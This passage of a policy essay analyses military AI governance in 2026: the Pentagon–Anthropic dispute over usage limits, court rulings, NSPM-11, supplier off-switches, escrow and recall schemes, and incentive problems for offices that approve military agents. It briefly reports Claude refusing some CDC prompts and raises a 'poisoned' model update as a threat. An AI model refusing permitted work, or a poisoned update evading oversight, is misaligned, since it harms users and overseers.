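| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests because of its training | They remain unless someone retrains the model |
| Filters and monitoring | Separate software scores or blocks requests | They work only if the military installs them |
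| Hosted access | The supplier closes the account or slows the service | The supplier cannot do this |
| Updates | A new version behaves differently | The military chooses whether to install it |
| End of support | The supplier stops providing repairs and new versions | The old version keeps running |

Anthropic supplies national security customers with models called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once a model is in service on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Monitoring software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and the cloud companies have tested it. Much of this comes from an Anthropic executive's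 declaration, which the government did not rebut.

The Pentagon uses Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, so a partner that runs the servers could presumably stop the service even though Anthropic could not.

Trained refusals are the most durable technical limit because they are part of the weights. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A brigade in battle could not wait for such a fix. An army that holds the weights could try to train a refusal away if its contract allows. But the retraining might also change other behaviour, so testers would have to re-examine the model.

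Ending support is slower and gives the customer time to adapt. In 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the Anthropic dispute as an apparent return to the tensions of that time.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

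American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, and did not treat these limits as a security risk. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

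On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the company's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's operational expertise. Anthropic also considered the limits essential to its founding purpose.

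Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

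The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it.

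The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum written the day before, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael was also negotiating the contract, and the department's regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Within days the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days.

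Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue there targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, for example by planting a malicious function in it. Lin held that open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company. It also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might well switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later argued that the real threat was a "poisoned" new version.

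Claude was excluded under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing.

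The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, it would justify excluding every supplier, so the case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on distrust of the company.

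On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although the California court has ruled against the other designation and the wider ban. However, Lin's ruling cites news reports from the spring that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

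### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June, while both cases were under way, the White House issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Section 2(c) covers any AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

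The wording leaves some doubt about what approval can permit. If the last phrase applies to the whole list, a supplier could disable an agent with the government's approval. If it applies only to modification, no company is allowed to have the ability to disable one, even with approval. The first reading is more sensible, because the second would forbid a supplier to help the government stop a dangerous agent.

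Section 2(c) uses the word "capability", and a supplier that hosts a model can switch it off even if it has promised not to. Read strictly, the section would therefore force the Pentagon to move every important model to computers under government control. But it accepts contractual clauses as a means of compliance, so a firm promise may be enough. The rule covers any "commercial entity", which would include a cloud company that runs someone else's model.

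NSPM-11 does not mention trained refusals or use the phrase "any lawful use". A refusal that the supplier disclosed and the Pentagon accepted before fielding probably complies. Adding an undisclosed refusal in a new version would probably be a material modification without the government's knowledge. The memorandum does not expressly forbid a company from declining a contract or letting one expire.

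Section 3(b) requires agency heads to direct the termination, as far as the law permits, of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. The termination may be for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency can grant a waiver for up to one year where national security requires it, but must report the waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

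The memorandum does not define a pattern or provide for a hearing. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. Until they do, a supplier that repeatedly objects to unsafe uses cannot be sure whether it is risking all its government work.

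### The case for government control

One argument against supplier restrictions is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide whether a lawful use is wise, because voters can remove elected officials but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

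An off-switch controlled from outside the armed forces is also a weakness in wartime. An enemy could hack the supplier, threaten its staff, or use a stolen login to disable every river drone at once. The supplier might also cut off the service under pressure from employees, investors or a foreign government. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but it does not apply to Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not switch it off.

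The need for quick decisions is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond those limits. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable for an officer with ninety seconds to decide.

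If both sides can read a supplier's limits before they sign, the Pentagon can reject them and buy another model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. A company that declines to sell for one purpose does not overrule an elected government, any more than a shipyard does when it declines to build submarines. The objection that the company is overruling the government becomes stronger if only one company makes a model good enough for the job, because its terms could then amount to a veto. In that case, the legislature might reasonably compel it to supply the model.

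### The case for supplier limits

A supplier has watched its model fail in training and in tests, and hears about faults from thousands of other customers. Anthropic judged that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The Pentagon should take such a judgment seriously but not treat it as final, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and the department's testers could try the model in military conditions.

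The second limit, on surveillance, depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agent could combine many records, each legal to hold, into a detailed picture of someone's life. If Anthropic is right, "any lawful use" permits too much until Congress changes the law. The company has no special authority to decide what the law should be, but it has as much right as any other business to refuse work it considers harmful.

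Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That suggests limits on these uses would have restricted the department little in the short term. But a contract term would bind it until the contract ended, even if a later official abandoned Parnell's position. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can already approve some weapons that choose their own targets.

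Limits from outside the government matter more where internal review is weak. The senior review does not cover most agents, and the deputy secretary can waive it for the weapons it does cover. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties. A supplier's refusal may then be the only outside objection before an agent enters service.

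A supplier's refusal is an unreliable check, though, and public safety should not depend on which company is willing to lose business. Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI already supply models to GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon can often find another company when one refuses. Suppliers also have financial reasons to stay silent. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and few companies would raise a second objection if it meant losing that much.

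### Arrangements that give the supplier a limited role

The simplest improvement is for suppliers to disclose which requests they trained a model to refuse. Lawfare reports that the government feared undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. The supplier of the river agent could list its model's trained refusals, and testers could look for others. If the model will not follow a boat with children aboard, the register should include that limit so that a sergeant can plan for it. Tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, as they may miss any other rare fault.

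A **duty to warn** would leave every decision with the army. If the supplier found a fault in version 4.2, it would have to tell the registrar within a day. It would not need to know where the army uses the agent, because the registrar can search for every entry that uses that version. The authorising official would record a reply to the warning, as with a tester's dissent. Since the supplier cannot see military prompts, the army should send it examples of errors that are safe to share. The contract should also specify that a warning in good faith does not count towards a "pattern of conduct" under NSPM-11, because otherwise the supplier's lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

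A **right to end support after notice** would let a company withdraw without suddenly depriving troops of the agent. Six months' notice is a reasonable starting point because the Pentagon gave itself roughly that long to remove Claude, and it would cover two full ninety-day authorisations of the river agent. A copy on the army's computers could keep running after that, but nobody would repair it, so the authorising official should require new tests before each renewal. An agent hosted by the company would stop on the last day of notice unless the army had moved or replaced it.

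NSPM-11 calls for a supply chain that nobody can sever in times of conflict, so the government would probably want to delay a supplier's departure during a war. The contract could allow one delay of six months, but an unlimited delay would leave the supplier with no real right to withdraw.

With **escrow**, a trusted third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the army if the supplier goes bankrupt or cuts off the service. With the source code alone, the army would have to retrain the model at enormous cost. The deposit must therefore include the weights, along with the software that runs them and the test materials. The army also needs suitable chips. Once a year, it should start the deposited copy, check its fingerprint and repeat the trial with 1,000 fishing boats.

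Escrow is most useful for hosted models and adds little where the army already holds the weights. It also creates another place from which a spy could steal the weights, and it does not give the army access to the supplier's engineers. The agreement has to specify whether the limits on use still apply after the weights are released. If they lapse, the army could escape them by provoking the supplier into leaving.

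A **joint recall** would deal with safety defects. Suppose a coastguard using the model discovers that version 4.2 often mistakes boats with covered decks for landing craft. The supplier sends the army 100 test videos, and the model gets 30 wrong. A revoking officer then suspends the model's power to redirect drones in all ten brigades. The supplier repairs the model, and the army tests the new version before anyone restores the permission. The supplier can start this process but cannot disable the model on its own, which should satisfy Section 2(c).

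If the army's testers cannot reproduce the fault, the authorising official should decide and record the reasons. If they can reproduce it and the official still does nothing, the supplier should be able to take its evidence to a cleared inspector outside the chain of command. The supplier could also give notice that it will end support.

A recall needs a narrow definition of a defect, such as a measurable failure to perform as the contract or the approved tests require. Otherwise a company could present a moral objection as a technical fault. Testers could settle part of Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons by measuring how often Claude confuses an ambulance with a military truck. Such tests would not settle the company's objection to surveillance, which would be stronger if a model tracked every American without error.

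## When the body that registers an agent gains from its deployment

An official who registers and approves agents may lose by objecting to one if the official's own organisation needs those agents to succeed, just as a supplier may lose business by objecting to a military use of its model. Even an honest, competent official in that position can approve too many agents, because most of the harm from a bad one falls on other people.

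### A small model of the problem

Suppose one office uses agents, keeps the register and decides which agents to approve. Let B be the benefit of an agent, p the probability that it fails disastrously, and H the harm if it does. The expected harm is pH, so approval is justified only when

B > pH

But the office bears only a share s of the harm. If it gets the whole benefit, it approves whenever

B > spH

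With B = 10, p = 0.02, H = 2,000 and s = 0.1, the expected harm is 40, four times the benefit. The office perceives a harm of only 0.1 × 40 = 4, so it approves.

With the same B and H, approval is justified only if the chance of disaster is below 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The office will approve any agent whose chance of disaster is below 10/(0.1 × 2,000), or 5%, so it wrongly approves those between 0.5% and 5%. It would refuse the agent with a 2% chance of disaster only if it bore more than a quarter of the harm.

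The share, s, depends on who gets hurt. If the river brigade's drones might hit its own soldiers, s could be 0.5, and the brigade would perceive a cost of 20 and refuse. If the drones are more likely to hit foreign fishermen, whose families cannot vote or easily sue, s could be well below 0.1. Secrecy lowers s further, because people don't blame an office for an accident they never hear about. Many officers also care about the civilians themselves, which raises s, but a sound procedure shouldn't depend on that.

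An office that gains little from an agent can make the opposite mistake. If it gets a share b of the benefit B and bears a share s of the expected harm pH, it approves the agent when bB > spH, and it is unbiased only if b equals s. A distant office with b = 0.02 and s = 0.1 approves an agent only if the benefit is more than five times the expected harm. It would reject many good agents, leaving the troops they would have protected worse off.

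### Why the same office revokes too late

Suppose the agent is already in service and testers find that it is more dangerous than they thought. Revocation is justified once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, but the office would lose the benefit of 10, so it waits for 5%. It must also admit that it approved a bad agent. If that embarrassment costs it E, it revokes only when

spH > B + E

With E = 6, the chance of disaster has to exceed 16/200, or 8%, which is sixteen times the justified level.

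Embarrassment affects impartial offices too. An office that bore all the harm would still wait for 0.8% instead of 0.5% before revoking an agent. That is a reason to have someone who did not approve the agent decide whether to revoke it, even where nobody doubts the approving office's motives. Assigning approval and revocation to different people is not enough if both work for a commander who needs the agent.

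### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities". The phrase usually means that a command can train its own forces and buy its own equipment, as US Special Operations Command does. Hegseth said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Each armed service will also create its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

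A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader who is on leave from directing the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. In a 30 November memorandum obtained by Vincent, they state that the command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" for the whole force.

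The memorandum also sets the timetable:

- **4 December 2026:** The project issues guidance to the forces and tells the services to create careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** It consults Congress on the acquisition and service-like authorities it wants.
- **7 January 2027:** The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander.
- **1 October 2027:** The command begins initial operations.

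A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has, according to the memorandum.

The project's measure of success affects the incentive problem more than its organisation chart does. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports an open letter in which West and Strasiser said they would judge the project by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that can be produced at scale, adding that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But speed of fielding measures only part of B and leaves out pH. An officer whose promotion depends on that speed gains from every approval and loses little from a bad one, at least until an accident happens.

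A sponsor that has to defend a large budget every year also has a reason not to report that its agents do not work. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing office for such systems, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. That would be roughly 240 times the $226 million or so that the group previously received. The Cipher Brief points out that it also exceeds the whole request for the Marine Corps. Congress may not approve the request, and Myers (2026), in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*, reported that the command could lose its funding.

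The Pentagon does not appear to have settled who would approve the command's systems. The command's autonomous weapons would still need the senior review under the published Directive 3000.09, and neither the command nor its commander would be among the reviewers. But if the command had powers like those of a service, it might submit its own weapons for review. It might also decide that a weapon is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, and the reviewers would not have to check that decision. It is also unclear who would register the command's planning agents and who could revoke them. The directive may not cover these agents.

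Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises reporting by The Intercept in which former defence officials predicted waste and fraud. The Intercept also wrote that the design of the command's purchasing powers thwarts oversight. The Pentagon has published too little about those powers for outsiders to judge them, and the officials who will negotiate them with Congress could still add checks.

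According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence bill would have created a robotics command responsible for training, doctrine and supplying forces to other combatant commands. Liang's summary of its duties does not mention buying weapons. The command would still want its systems to succeed, but it would have less control over which ones the department bought.

### One manager to buy, test and stop

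The conflict is clearer in a post that Hegseth created before he announced the command. On 29 June 2026 he signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager's portfolio includes small and medium drones, most uncrewed ships, ground robots, counter-drone weapons, and software for autonomy and swarms, but excludes existing major programmes. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) noted that the memorandum named nobody to the post.

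| Matter | What the manager may do | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Approve programmes at their main milestones and direct the services' purchases | The secretary or deputy secretary may give a programme to another official |
| Money | Direct changes to each programme's budget request | The deputy secretary settles disputes |
| Safety | Set the safety certification standards | The under secretary for policy leads on changes to policy |
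| Testing | Oversee operational tests and decide when a system is ready for mass production | The services give support |
| Stopping | Halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows | Nobody named |
| Secrecy | Decide which information to classify | The manager consults the under secretary for intelligence |
| Congress | Lead contact about the portfolio | The legislative and budget offices coordinate |

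These powers cover most of the roles that a register should separate. The manager would set the standard a system must meet, oversee its test and decide whether to stop the system, while also wanting it to succeed. The power to halt fielding is valuable, and Directive 3000.09 gives nobody an equivalent duty. But the manager would have to use that power against programmes the manager had approved and paid for, which is where E is largest.

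The manager may also contribute to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from other parts of the department. If those staff include testers, a tester's career could depend partly on the manager whose drones they are judging.

The memorandum has some safeguards. The manager has no authority over how commanders use forces in operations, and the department's general counsel supervises the manager's lawyers. The senior review is also still in force. However, the memorandum creates an executive board to guide the manager, and the board includes three of the four officials who approve autonomous weapons in that review: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, has no guaranteed seat. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review, chairs the board. The board members may still judge a weapon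 strictly, but they would be reviewing the results of a programme they had helped to direct.

### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

In a directive dated 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. He also ordered a single process to cut security approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected copy of his guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026). The June memorandum had placed that task force under the portfolio manager.

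A good argument for this rule is that a reviewer who delays a jammer suffers nothing when a drone hits a barracks the jammer would have protected. In the model, the reviewer's b is close to zero, and a record of delays corrects for that.

The correction can easily go too far. A reviewer who gains nothing from an agent and perceives a downside of 4 will refuse it. If every refusal also brings a penalty of 5, the reviewer will approve it, although the expected harm is 40. The memorandum would be fairer if officials also had to record harm from weapons they had approved too quickly. Both records would need to go to someone other than the task force, which wants the weapons and would otherwise receive a list of the people who delayed them.

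Most of these weapons protect bases and fire at drones, so they pose less danger to people than a drone that hunts vehicles. Falling debris and jammed civilian signals are risks, but they rarely justify months of delay. The rule would be much harder to defend if the Pentagon extended it to offensive weapons.

### The cuts to the testing office

The main internal check on programmes' optimistic claims about their weapons is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, to give the defence secretary and Congress an independent view of whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal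 review that found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. Military Times (2025) gave a smaller starting figure of 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, probably because it counted people in post and GAO counted authorised posts. GAO found that several factors had shortened the list of programmes, so the staff cuts may explain only part of that change. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited many of GAO's findings in an August letter to Hegseth, which Warren's office (2026) published.

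GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. For about two months they also lost access to the central store of test data, which a contractor ran. The office had lost its senior civilians, whose rank had helped it argue with the military leaders of weapons programmes. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

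Agents and drones are especially likely to escape the office's attention. Its firmest legal duties concern major programmes, which are a small part of the new portfolio manager's work. Many newer systems use a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch that route more closely, yet in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. GAO was also concerned that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests, and it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

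The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by the end of July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes this as the removal of all its public reports. Fewer tests and fewer published results both lower s, because a sponsor is less likely to face consequences for a fault that nobody finds.

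### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

No armed force has published the data needed to show whether registrars that gain from deployment approve bad agents. The best experimental evidence on this kind of conflict of interest comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

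The economists worked with the state regulator and 473 plants for two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system, in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. The other plants stayed under the old system. A separate team rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings for accuracy, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

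Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant that exceeded the limit as compliant. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. The incentives mattered more than the auditors' character, since auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one.

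Part of this should apply to military agents. A second team can repeat a trial on 1,000 videos of fishing boats as easily as a reading from a chimney, and can catch a tester who reports 11 errors when there were 60. Military testers do not compete for customers, so they probably falsify results outright less often. But they may depend on the sponsor for postings, evaluations or access to equipment, and they can help a sponsor without lying, for example by choosing a clear day for the test.

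The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of pay and the checks at once, so it does not show how well each works alone. The regulator also did not own the factories. An armed force that assigns testers at random but lets the sponsor decide what to do with bad results would lack that outside authority.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a manufacturer's employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false data.

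The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let selected employees of a manufacturer certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they perceived undue pressure. The House transportation committee published that figure in its final report of September 2020, in which it blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA.

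MCAS is the closest parallel to an AI agent. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but that key certification engineers did not. The same could happen with an agent if officials approved a cautious version and the sponsor then treated each new power as a minor update.

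The disaster also shows a limit of the model. Making an institution pay for accidents is not enough to prevent them if the person who signs the approval expects none. The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so the company bore a very large share of the harm, but that did not prevent them. The people who made the decisions had schedules to meet, and they underestimated p, the probability of an accident.

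Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and anyone at the company who interferes with that work can face a fine. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced but not removed the opportunities to retaliate against these employees, because managers could still influence the employees' pay and their order in layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates for individual aircraft, in alternate weeks.

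In the armed forces, as at Boeing, the staff who know the most about a system work for people who want it finished. The armed forces are in some respects worse placed, because no outside regulator can ground a military agent, whereas the FAA could ground Boeing's aircraft, and airlines, foreign regulators and passengers all had reason to demand it. But a brigade whose soldiers must fly with or fight beside an agent may bear more of the harm than an office worker at a manufacturer.

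### The case for letting users register their own agents

The river brigade that uses the agent knows things an outside registrar does not, such as which ferries look like landing craft and when the fog comes in. An official at headquarters might approve a test that accounts for neither. This is a strong reason to let the brigade propose trials and explain the results, but it can do that without also deciding whether the agent has passed.

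Speed is a better reason for self-registration, especially in war. If an enemy changes its jamming every week and outside approval takes a month, the agent will always be out of date. Some of that delay is avoidable, because testers who join a project early can find faults before the final approval. In December 2025 GAO recommended changes to Pentagon policy that would bring testers in early and make testing more iterative. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The user could also authorise an urgently needed agent for a short period, with an outside body deciding within days.

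Secrecy justifies keeping the group of reviewers small, because each extra office could leak the plan, but not limiting it to people who want the agent. Including one cleared official from outside the programme adds little risk of a leak.

An outside registrar would decide whether a brigade may use an agent at all, and the commander would decide when and where to use it within the registrar's limits. A commander who must answer for the result can reasonably object, on grounds of unity of command, when an office far from the fighting withholds the tools. The Cipher Brief says that a commander remains responsible for the whole mission and argues that autonomous systems are necessary to survive and win on a modern battlefield. But commanders already lead units without certifying their own aircraft as safe to fly or deciding which weapons are lawful.

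A similar argument applies to AutoWarCom. The Cipher Brief cites Space Command and Cyber Command as precedents for combining scattered efforts, which may well reduce waste. But the new command could build, buy and train while another office registered its agents.

Users should register their own agents when those agents can do little damage. In the model, approval cannot be wrong if H is no greater than B, whatever the probability p that the agent fails. An agent that fills in travel forms on GenAI.mil probably meets that test, and outsiders could not examine every agent there anyway. Whether users may register an agent themselves should depend on the worst harm it could do rather than on p, because a user who gains from deployment can more easily underestimate p than deny that a drone carries a warhead.

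### Remedies and how they fail

Separate budgets stop a sponsor from cutting the registrar's funding, and they cost little compared with the weapons. Half a percent of the $54 billion request would be $270 million a year, slightly less than the $300 million or more that the Pentagon expected to save annually by shrinking the testing office. But a separate budget is safe only if the sponsor's superiors do not control it. The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job, yet the next request proposed the two-thirds cut. Tying the registrar's budget to spending on agents would protect it better, but would also give the registrar a reason to want more agents, and a fee for each registration would be worse. A fixed sum that Congress sets for several years avoids both problems, though it may not keep up with the workload.

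Assigning testers at random is the remedy with the best evidence. An army could keep a pool of testers from several services and draw a team for each agent. It would need more testers than it uses, and some would lack the right expertise, as already happens in the shrunken testing office. Sponsors could still undermine random assignment by influencing who joins the pool, or by repeating a trial until the agent passes. The weekly check suspends an agent at nine errors in 200 boats, so an agent with a 5% error rate has about a 33% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 70% if the sponsor can try three times and submit the best result. The register should therefore include every trial, even those that the sponsor stopped early.

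Random checks on the testers' work make lying risky. If a second team repeats a random 20% of trials, a tester who falsifies ten has about an 11% chance that none of them is repeated. The second team needs a different superior from the first, or one senior officer can pressure both.

Recording dissent takes the least effort of the remedies, because a tester can write down an objection in an hour or so. It makes a bad approval riskier for the official who signs it, since an investigator will later find the warning. Sponsors can defeat it by persuading testers not to write down an objection, or by classifying the file so highly that hardly anyone can read it. An objection about possible deaths should therefore go automatically to an inspector outside the command. Even so, the official can read the warning, reject it and approve the agent.

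With automatic expiry, the office must act to keep an agent rather than to remove it, so nobody has to admit a mistake. In the model, this removes E, and the office gives up the agent when the chance of disaster reaches 5% rather than 8%. That threshold stays above 0.5% because the office still bears only a tenth of the harm. If each of the river agent's twelve entries lasted ninety days, they would need about 49 renewals a year, and a late renewal could leave a brigade without its drones. Offices under pressure will copy the old application and change the date. The sponsor's own side could be allowed one short extension, after which an outside official should have to decide.

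Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, can demand documents and interview staff without the sponsor's consent. They are most useful for finding patterns across many agents, such as a command that never records a failed test. They are slow, often begin work after the harm is done, and would need to hire people who understand AI. The defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector who fears dismissal may avoid the most important programmes, so the law should at least let the deputy continue an open inquiry after the inspector leaves.

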